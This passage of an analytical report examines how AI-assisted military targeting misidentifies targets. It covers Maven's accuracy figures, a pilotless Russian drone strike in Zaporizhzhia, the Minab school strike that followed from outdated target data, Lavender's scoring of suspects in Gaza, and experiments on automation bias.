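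Engineers can correct domain shift by retraining the model on new, labeled pictures, but collecting and labeling them takes time. A force may have to fight the first days of a war with its least suitable software, and a model retrained overnight has had little testing.

The most widely quoted figures for Maven come from this earlier period. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that in tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the training data focused on deserts and that the success rate dropped in other surroundings.

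Some later articles make these figures look current. In a 2026 story about the war with Iran, for example, Military Times writes that Maven "can correctly identify objects at roughly 60% accuracy", though it credits the 2024 report. The figures come from tests done more than a year before that war began, so they do not measure how accurate Maven was in Iran. CSIS says Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024 but gives no error rate.

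Even as a record of past performance, the 60% figure is incomplete. A commander also needs to know how many false alarms the software raised for each correct identification, and how common real targets were in the test. The 84% figure for analysts lacks the same information, though it does show that people also make many recognition errors.

Domain shift is most dangerous when the confidence score stays high. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One report from December 2021, describes such a case. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental program for recognising missiles that performed well with data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. When the task changed to finding several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right only about 25% of the time.

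The program's confidence score was still 90%, according to Military Times. "It was confidently wrong," said Simpson, who blamed the training data instead of the algorithm. A reviewer who trusted every label with a score above 80% would have accepted many of the mistakes.

Defense One's account of the test refers to a surface-to-surface missile, while HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* refers to a surface-to-air one. More importantly, the 25% figure comes from a general's spoken summary of one experiment. The experiment shows that performance can collapse while confidence stays high, but not how often this happens to software in service.

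If testers find that a camera mistakes trees for people, they can warn the unit that will use it, and the soldiers can prepare for the error. *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a Popular Science article about a later UNIDIR report on data problems, considers an error that never came up in testing. If an infrared sensor took the heat of several clustered radiators for people, for example, the soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

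Some errors, however, are easy to see. The same article describes a 2020 presentation where an executive of a military sensor company boasted that an algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The accompanying video marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

### Drones that choose the object on arrival

In most attack drones with recognition software, a pilot still chooses the target vehicle on a screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last stretch of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software may lose the vehicle or switch to the one beside it, but a person has at least looked at the original target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024 and that Russian developers announced serial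 production of a homing drone, the Tyuvik, in May 2025.

A self-targeting drone operates without a pilot. When it arrives, its software searches the camera image for objects on its target list, and the drone attacks one that matches. These drones appeal to both sides in Ukraine because pilots have become prime targets. Without a pilot, nobody looks at the box, label or score that the software assigns to an object before the drone attacks it.

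On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told him that the drone had no human pilot.

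By their account, people chose the petrol station before the launch. The drone also carried pictures of the terrain to help it follow landmarks and stay on course. Near the station, its software selected the exact object to strike, most likely the propane tanks. The drone never reached them. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a nearby building.

Some of the drones Russia has tested did not explode, so investigators could take them apart. They had cameras but no antennas, and each contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The Times photographed the computers in two of the drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Ukrainian officials said that the computer from the attack was not encrypted, so they could see its stored terrain pictures and learn from its code which kinds of target the drone had been trained to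 attack.

This evidence is stronger about the hardware than about how the target was chosen. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The lack of an antenna rules out a pilot using radio, but a drone without an antenna can still fly to preset coordinates, and the camera and computer could be there only for navigation. The code is the best evidence that the software picked its own target, and the public account of the code comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. Their account fits the recovered parts and the expert opinions that Kramer collected, so it is probably right, but no independent party has publicly confirmed it.

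The attack is also a poor example of misidentification. Ukrainian air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks in petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. People therefore chose to attack a petrol station, and nothing in Kramer's account suggests that the software mistook one object for another. The known malfunction was in the drone's flight. Had the drone worked as intended, it would have struck fuel tanks at a civilian site and might have killed more people.

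The case does show that a self-targeting drone removes a pilot's chance to call off an attack. Bubynets was fleeing when the drone came down. A pilot watching live video might have seen people there and turned away, or might have gone ahead, but the drone had no antenna, so nobody could make that choice. A detector can also identify a propane tank correctly without detecting the people next to it, unless its designers have trained it to recognise people and programmed the drone to break off when it does.

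Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the drone had been "trained in virtual reality" to track specific objects. Computer-generated scenes are a cheap source of labelled pictures, but they risk domain shift, a mismatch between the training pictures and what the drone sees in use. Simulated tanks may be cleaner and better lit than the ones at a real petrol station, with less clutter around them.

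Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that Zaporizhzhia would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. But the OECD's earlier *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the V2U had already attacked groups of people, including at markets. Whether Zaporizhzhia was the first case depends on how much documentation one requires.

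Some experts argue for putting recognition software in weapons because an artillery shell falls wherever the gun sent it, while a weapon with the software can at least check what it is about to hit. This is a good argument if these weapons replace shells and can call off an attack when civilians appear, but it is much weaker if the software replaces a pilot who was already watching through a camera.

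Digital Trends reports that Ukraine has also tested self-targeting drones, against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former Ukrainian defence minister, told the Times that these tests had killed no civilians. He was speaking about his own side's weapons, and his claim would be hard to check if the drones sent no video back.

An earlier Ukrainian test reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which cites New Scientist, a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut two years before, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), published two months later, appears to describe the same test, but places it near Chasiv Yar, a town just west of Bakhmut, and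 still treats it as unconfirmed.

An order to destroy everything in an area requires little of the recognition software. If nearly everyone there is an enemy soldier, even a crude detector will usually be right. Civilians' safety then depends on whether the commander is correct about who is in the area.

Recognition is much harder when a drone has to pick out particular targets that the enemy has hidden. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. He told Military Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open. His company leaves the final decision to an operator to protect civilians, and every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Military Times said the same.

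Matviyuk's figure is one manufacturer's estimate, and it covers missed targets, not wrong ones. Lowering the threshold would help drones catch more camouflaged vehicles, but they would also attack more things that only faintly resemble a vehicle. Better training pictures could reduce both errors, but the enemy can change its camouflage in the meantime.

American efforts have had similar trouble. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the drones the Pentagon hopes to use in a war with China. Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but they were hard to get working on many different drones. She told Hendrix that ocean spray on a drone boat's lens could sometimes make the software lose track of a ship.

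People involved in these programmes have told Manson that the military would accept more errors at sea than in a city. They argue that if war broke out, commercial ships would have time to leave, and commanders could treat everything in a marked area of water as hostile. The software would then only need to detect a ship, without identifying it. Like the reported order to the quadcopters, this plan makes up for weak recognition by assuming a high base rate of hostile targets. A fishing boat that missed the warning or could not leave in time would count as a target, and so might an American ship that strayed into the area.

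## Outdated records and scored suspects: errors in the data behind target lists

A target list can be wrong even if every camera, program and missile works. Buildings don't move, so armed forces pick many of their targets years ahead and keep them in databases. If a barracks closes and a clinic moves in, the coordinates are still right but the label is wrong, and a missile that flies exactly to those coordinates will hit the clinic.

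Outdated entries build up on a target list even if no one makes a new mistake. Suppose that 1% of a country's military buildings pass into civilian use every year, and that analysts listed 1,000 of them ten years ago and have not checked since. About 96 of the entries would now be wrong (1,000 × (1 − 0.99^10)), and nothing on the list would show which ones. The 1% is hypothetical, but the number of wrong entries grows with the age of the list as long as the rate is above zero.

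### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account of how the school became a target is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg report syndicated in the Los Angeles Times. Anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg about many small failures rather than one disastrous decision.

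The school stood on land that had been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. American analysts had classified the site as military, and the classification stayed in the records after the building's use changed.

The change was visible in satellite pictures. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had gone up between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers nearby disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Bloomberg's analysis of commercial satellite pictures suggests that the walls and entrances were finished by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows play markings on the ground beside a football pitch. The school also had a website, and Reuters's *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) cites archived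 copies of it.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the remarks never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that a listed target may get no further review until someone considers striking it. Minab got more attention than that, but a letter from Senator Kaine's office to the defence secretary complains that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target.

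The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of press reports on the inquiry, adds that its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs MIDB, had also given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, according to The New York Times.

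Newer pictures alone might not have corrected the entry. The Decoder repeats a report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, roughly two years after the walls went up, and would already have shown the change. To notice it, someone would have had to compare the pictures with older ones or ask why a site listed as a naval base had a playground.

Senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* describes the warnings as messages to officials that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US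 ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts could not update all the records before the attack began.

The Minab entry then went into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff spent hours listing proposed targets and checking how each served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and left little time to finalise any of them.

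Some review still took place, though its depth is uncertain. Former military leaders told Albergotti (2026), for the Semafor report *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people normally recheck the entry for a fixed target chosen in advance 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something looks odd, they can ask for a computer-vision program to compare satellite images for changes, but it is unclear whether anyone did. American doctrine also provides for "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official said skipping this step for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder could not establish whether Central Command had started it.

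A civilian-harm team might also have looked at the site. These teams map who lives and works around a target, estimate how many of them will be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration had expanded the teams after a mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them, cutting several teams by about 90% to fewer than 20 people in all. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

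No one on the team reviewed Minab before the strike. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory. It is uncertain whether a review would have raised doubts about the building, but a team that maps civilian surroundings would have had a reason to look for a school.

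The war began that Saturday morning, and teachers were sending the children home when the missiles arrived. A teacher who survived said the second hit less than a minute after the first, which left no realistic time for anyone to see what the first had done and call off the second. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates reports of civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. The Iranian prosecutor for Minab counted 156 dead, including an unborn child. Both totals are lower than early estimates, some of which approached 200.

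### Whether the software or its users were to blame

In the first weeks, accounts differed on what the building had been mislabeled as. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report in which one source said the building was on the target list as a factory. Another source mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether planners had confused the two. Later accounts suggest the building was still listed under its old naval classification.

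The former officials who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite pictures to build target lists, rather than AI, which many had first suspected. Officials briefed on the early inquiry likewise told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, described the strike to The Intercept (2026) as a failure of basic targeting standards. He said that targeters often relied on outdated imagery, but that the first image and data they receive are "just the start".

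Bloomberg's sources later gave software a larger role, saying that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how people use military AI, describes a form of automation bias that fits this account, in which users fail to act because the machine raised no alert.

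According to the Los Angeles Times, a spokesperson for Palantir, Maven's main contractor, said that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was "at fault". Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to expect things of such tools that the contract does not promise.

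These accounts are partly compatible because they concern different parts of the failure. People wrote the old classification and failed to correct it, as Semafor's sources said. The claim of overreliance on AI is about why nobody caught the error in February 2026. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight there because they took part in the investigation and spoke months later, while Semafor relied on former officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. However, all the sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted to protect their own office.

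None of the public evidence shows that Maven software labelled an image of the school as a naval building. Palantir's denial is therefore plausible if "at fault" means that the software malfunctioned, but it does not settle whether the design was good enough for the job. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said that it had already caught some anomalies. The company evidently could build such a check, and some users had assumed that Maven already had one.

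The role of chatbot technology is less clear. The Decoder repeats reports that Claude, Anthropic's large language model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets from inside Maven on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account shows that Claude was involved in the Minab entry.

Albergotti argues that the software was not to blame and that AI would probably have avoided this mistake. A closer look at the satellite pictures or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it by scanning Iranian business listings. This is a good argument for adding automated checks, but nobody has published a test of how well they would work. A program that flags every new wall would also flag many sites that are still military bases, and the people who had too little time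 to check the target list would have to sort through the alerts. There are also no public figures for how many wrong targets Palantir's new function misses or how many correct ones it flags.

According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, also believes a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he described targeting as a dying career field that had declined over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people to do the work. An order to verify every target achieves little without enough trained people to carry it out.

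The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this, but it has not released them. The investigators submitted their work to Central Command in April, according to the Los Angeles Times, and officials later described the report as nearly complete. News broke in mid-October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* quotes a Pentagon official as saying the investigation was still going on. A House bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to send the report to the Armed Services Committee, but that period would not start while the Pentagon calls the investigation unfinished.

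The report does not appear to have come out since the elections. *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), 72news.ru's Russian digest of an article in The Atlantic, said on 22 November that the Pentagon had not disclosed the causes of the strike, among other things. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*, written about ten months into the war, mentions reports that officials have deliberately delayed inquiries into civilian deaths in Iran.

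In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike the same day, Hindustan Times reported. The mission said that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The finding is compatible with misidentification, because attackers who do not know that a building is a school can still be guilty of doing too little to find out.

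### Why several reviews can fail together

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target. The chance that all of them miss a school depends on whether they look at different evidence.

Suppose three reviewers check a list in turn, and each misses 10% of the wrong entries. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given wrong entry only 0.1% of the time (10% × 10% × 10%). But if they all trust the same record, they may miss the same entries, and up to 10% can get through. With 100 wrong entries per list, an average of one gets through for every ten lists in the first case, and up to ten per list in the second.

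Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. Let *s* be the share of wrong entries that nobody can spot from the record, and *m* the chance that a reviewer misses any other wrong entry. Then:

*share of wrong entries that pass three reviews = s + (1 − s) × m³*

If *s* is 5% and *m* is about 5.3%, each reviewer still misses 10% of the errors. About 5% of the errors pass all three reviews, 50 times as many as if the reviewers' misses were independent. The shared record accounts for only half of each reviewer's misses but nearly all the errors that get through.

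A fourth reviewer who reads the same record will catch almost none of the errors that the record hides. Even a fairly careless check against outside evidence catches far more. If ten wrong entries have survived review, and someone compares them with current maps and local websites but misses 30% of the errors, three remain.

At Minab, several of the checks depended on one label. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data marked the school as a military target, and officers at Central Command used those data to create the coordinates. A lawyer who believed that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard's navy could properly approve it as a target. The former officials who spoke to Albergotti said that lawyers scrutinise the list and that a target identified as a school would have been removed. That is true, but the review doesn't help if the school is listed as something else.

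Central Command had ways to get outside evidence. According to The New York Times, intelligence officers are supposed to update the agency's old data with pictures or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. A civilian-harm review could have been another partly independent check. Staff who expected Maven to flag outdated entries were relying on a check that did not exist.

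A shared record explains why the individual reviews were weak, but the bypassed warnings show that not everyone trusted that record blindly. If the warnings covered a large part of the Iranian list, commanders could tell from them that it probably contained errors, but not where. They could still have postponed strikes on any building that nobody had recently rechecked, and they were responsible for the decision to go ahead despite the warnings.

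Errors in target data can lead to misidentification even when no AI is involved. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the CIA relied on outdated maps and concluded that a building in Belgrade was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and an airstrike on it killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that year that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

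Software can worsen the problem of outdated records by carrying more old entries through to an attack in the same amount of time, or reduce it by bringing in evidence that the original analysts did not have. In February 2026, Maven could draw on more than 150 data sources, but the one important remark about Minab was in a tool outside the official database.

### Lavender and the scoring of suspects

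Satellite pictures could have shown what the building at Minab was, but a program that searches for militants has to work from indirect signs, because no picture can show whether someone belongs to an armed group. Israel's army used a program called Lavender to search for militants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues describe Lavender and another program, Gospel, as decision-support systems that generated targeting recommendations and searched large databases of suspected combatants.

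Much of the public description of Lavender comes from an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to Abraham anonymously. By their account, Lavender learned from data on people the army already believed to be militants. It looked for features these people had in common, then gave most people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants.

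Abraham also cites a book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit, which gives examples of features such a program might use, such as being in a messaging group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. Militants may be more likely to do each of these things, but plenty of other people do them too.

Frequent phone changes can become much weaker evidence that a man is a militant even if militants' behaviour stays the same. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 30,000 of 500,000 men are militants, and that 60% of the militants and 5% of the other men often change phones. That gives 18,000 militants and 23,500 others, so 43% of the men who often change phones are militants. Now suppose that a war drives people from their homes, and the share of other men who often change phones rises to 20% because they have lost or broken them. There are now 94,000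 such men, and militants' share of the men who often change phones falls to 16%.

A real program would combine many features and do better than this, but the features are not independent. A family that flees its home may change its address, phones and messaging groups in the same week. A program that treats these changes as three separate signs of militancy will overstate the case against every member of the family.

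The examples the program learns from can also be wrong. One officer told Abraham that the people who trained Lavender used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Hamas governed Gaza as well as commanding fighters, so its payroll included rescue workers, police and clerks. A program trained on their records will search for similar people.

Someone had to choose the Lavender score above which the army would treat a person as a suspected militant, and the officers said that this threshold changed over time. At one point the program had marked about 37,000 people. Lowering the threshold would have lengthened the list even if no one else in Gaza had joined an armed group.

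Early in the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They concluded that the program correctly identified Hamas affiliation about 90% of the time, and the army then approved its wide use. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them would have had no such affiliation.

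The 3,700 figure comes from multiplying the sample's error rate by the size of the list, not from counting people. It is also not a death toll, because being listed did not mean that an attack followed. Even if the check was fair, a sample of that size leaves a wide margin of error. With 300 people in the sample and 30 errors, the usual 95% range for the error rate is about 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on the full list.

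A moving threshold creates a larger problem, because an error rate measured at one setting does not apply at another. Errors also tend to be more common just above the threshold, where the evidence is weakest. Suppose that 10% of all 37,000 entries were wrong, but only 5% of the 20,000 with the highest scores. The other 17,000 entries would then contain 2,700 of the 3,700 errors, so about 16% of them would be wrong. An officer who relied on the overall figure of 10% would substantially underestimate the chance that one of these 17,000 people was listed by mistake.

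The staff who checked the sample had no sure way to find out whether Lavender was right. They could compare its result with the army's other intelligence on the same person, but that intelligence may have come from the same phone records and informants. If both were wrong in the same way, the staff would have counted an error as a success. Even a correct finding of affiliation with Hamas would not show that someone was a fighter. If some of the people in the "right" 90% were police officers or clerks, the share of people wrongly marked as militants was higher than 10%.

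Israel's army rejected this description of Lavender. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. This is hard to reconcile with the officers' account of a program that scored people, but the officers were anonymous, and the 10% figure depends on their description of an internal check.

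Accounts also differ on how much checking the analysts did. Some of Abraham's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, mostly to make sure it was a man. Kahn and colleagues call early reports that reviewers had only seconds "likely incorrect", citing later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They make the point in a footnote to a study of American cadets and do not examine the Israeli evidence themselves, so it casts doubt on the 20-second claim without disproving it.

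If Kahn and colleagues are right, responsibility shifts from hurried analysts to the commanders who set the standard. A commander who accepts a list that is 90% right does not know which people are on it by mistake, but has good reason to expect attacks on such people and can estimate how often they will happen. Each of these attacks is still a misidentification, but it is an accident only in the sense that nobody intended that particular one.

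More time would help only if the analysts used it to look for different evidence. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked people using a phone that had once belonged to a Hamas operative. An analyst could study that phone's old records for an hour and become more certain that its new owner was a militant.

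## Whether human review catches the error

Armed forces usually answer worries about faulty targeting software by pointing to the people who check its output. At Minab, the evidence that would have revealed the error never reached the commanders. Experiments have mostly studied instead how people respond when software gives advice that conflicts with their own judgment.

Suppose a program labels a truck as a rocket launcher, and an analyst can accept or reject the label. There are four possible outcomes, and Kahn and colleagues name them as follows:

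| | Analyst follows the advice | Analyst rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Reviewers can get civilians killed by trusting a system too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and shot it down.

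An analyst who follows a program's wrong advice may be acting reasonably, rather than showing automation bias, if the picture is too blurred to judge and the program is usually right. To measure automation bias, experimenters need cases in which people could have seen the right answer for themselves, and some of the experiments do not include such cases.

### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

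*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, participants saw a teammate's recommendation and could change their answer.

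Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI program or a human analyst, and whether the advice was right. They also described some teammates as extensively tested and trained, and others as still in testing.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often when the advice came from a well-tested human, but when the teammate was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. The description raised switching by less than two percentage points.

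Knowledge of AI had a larger effect. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their familiarity and experience with AI and on two factual questions. Participants with the lowest scores had about a 20% chance of changing their answer on the AI's advice. The chance rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% at the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. If so, a short introductory course could make reviewers trust AI more without teaching them when to doubt it. The estimate for the highest scores is uncertain, though, because only 25 participants answered both factual questions correctly.

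Some of the advice was also right, so switching was not always a mistake. The average participant got 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing lose little by taking someone else's guess. The survey is therefore better evidence of whose advice people take than of how often that advice causes errors.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring error. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds and the public in 11.6%. (The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but the cadets' rate is still a little over half the public's.)

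The cadets also considered how well tested the adviser was, switching in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. For the young members of the public, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of these trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages understate the risk because the total includes trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, according to a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI.

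Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful because the trials appear to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed. A cadet who keeps a right answer in such a round has not rejected any advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516 trials, and the 236 cadets would have produced about 524 if every easier round with AI advice counted (236 × 5 rounds × 4/9 with AI advice). They also caution that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

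The cadets' better resistance to wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. West Point teaches cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this may have helped but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public group. They were all at one American academy, while the public group came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested.

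The public sample took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. But chatbots spread widely in those years, and many people will have learned from using them that a fluent program can be wrong. A public sample from 2025 might have been more sceptical, which would narrow the gap.

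### Advice that people cannot check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference in a simulated drone mission. Participants were first reminded that mistakes could kill children. They then saw eight grey images, one after another, for about two-thirds of a second each. Each image had a symbol marking it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

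In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their answer in 58% of the rounds where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72% of the time, but accuracy fell to 54% after the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed their answer in 67% of those rounds, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

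Random advice does this damage because most first answers were right, so there were more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. In 100 disagreements in the laboratory, participants changed about 38 right answers to wrong ones and 20 wrong answers to right ones. (The two numbers have to add up to about 58, the reversals, and differ by about 18, the fall in accuracy. This assumes that first answers in those rounds were as accurate as in the rest.)

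The contrast with the aircraft survey is smaller than it looks. Holbrook and colleagues counted only the rounds in which the robot disagreed with the participant, while the aircraft survey's 23% is a share of all rounds with advice. If that advice was right half the time at random, it contradicted the participant in half the rounds. If people also almost never changed an answer the advice agreed with, as in the drone experiments, the 9,000 adults changed their answers in about 46% of disagreements. By the same reasoning, the cadets did so in about 28%.

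Much of the remaining difference probably comes from whether people could check. A participant in an easier aircraft round could compare the wing with a guide, but participants in the drone task could no longer see the symbol. Those who reversed their answers had initially rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Deferring when unsure is sensible if the adviser is any good. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they received no feedback, so they had little chance to discover that its advice was useless.

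A human appearance made little difference. Online, people reversed their decisions 65% of the time when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box, and 68% of the time when the robot was an animated humanoid. A label on a targeting screen could therefore be nearly as persuasive as a talking robot.

Whether a military reviewer can catch an error depends largely on the evidence available. An analyst with a clear, recent picture of a truck can check the label against it, much like a participant in an easier aircraft round. An analyst using a score like Lavender's to judge whether a man belongs to an armed group may have nothing comparable to look at.

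### Tests with serving personnel

For the US Navy study *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) recruited 41 active-duty personnel with formal training in searching sonar scans of the sea floor for threats, and analysed data from 36 of them. Software circled possible targets on the scans, and the operators accepted or rejected each one. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at secret rates meant to match those of systems in service.

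Each operator did four sessions of up to three hours, one of them without the software, over about 24 hours without sleep. Smith and colleagues measured misuse as the share of the software's false alarms that an operator accepted, and disuse as the share of its correct cues that the operator rejected. The operators were fairly good at telling when to rely on the software, but when alert, they detected targets no better with it than without it.

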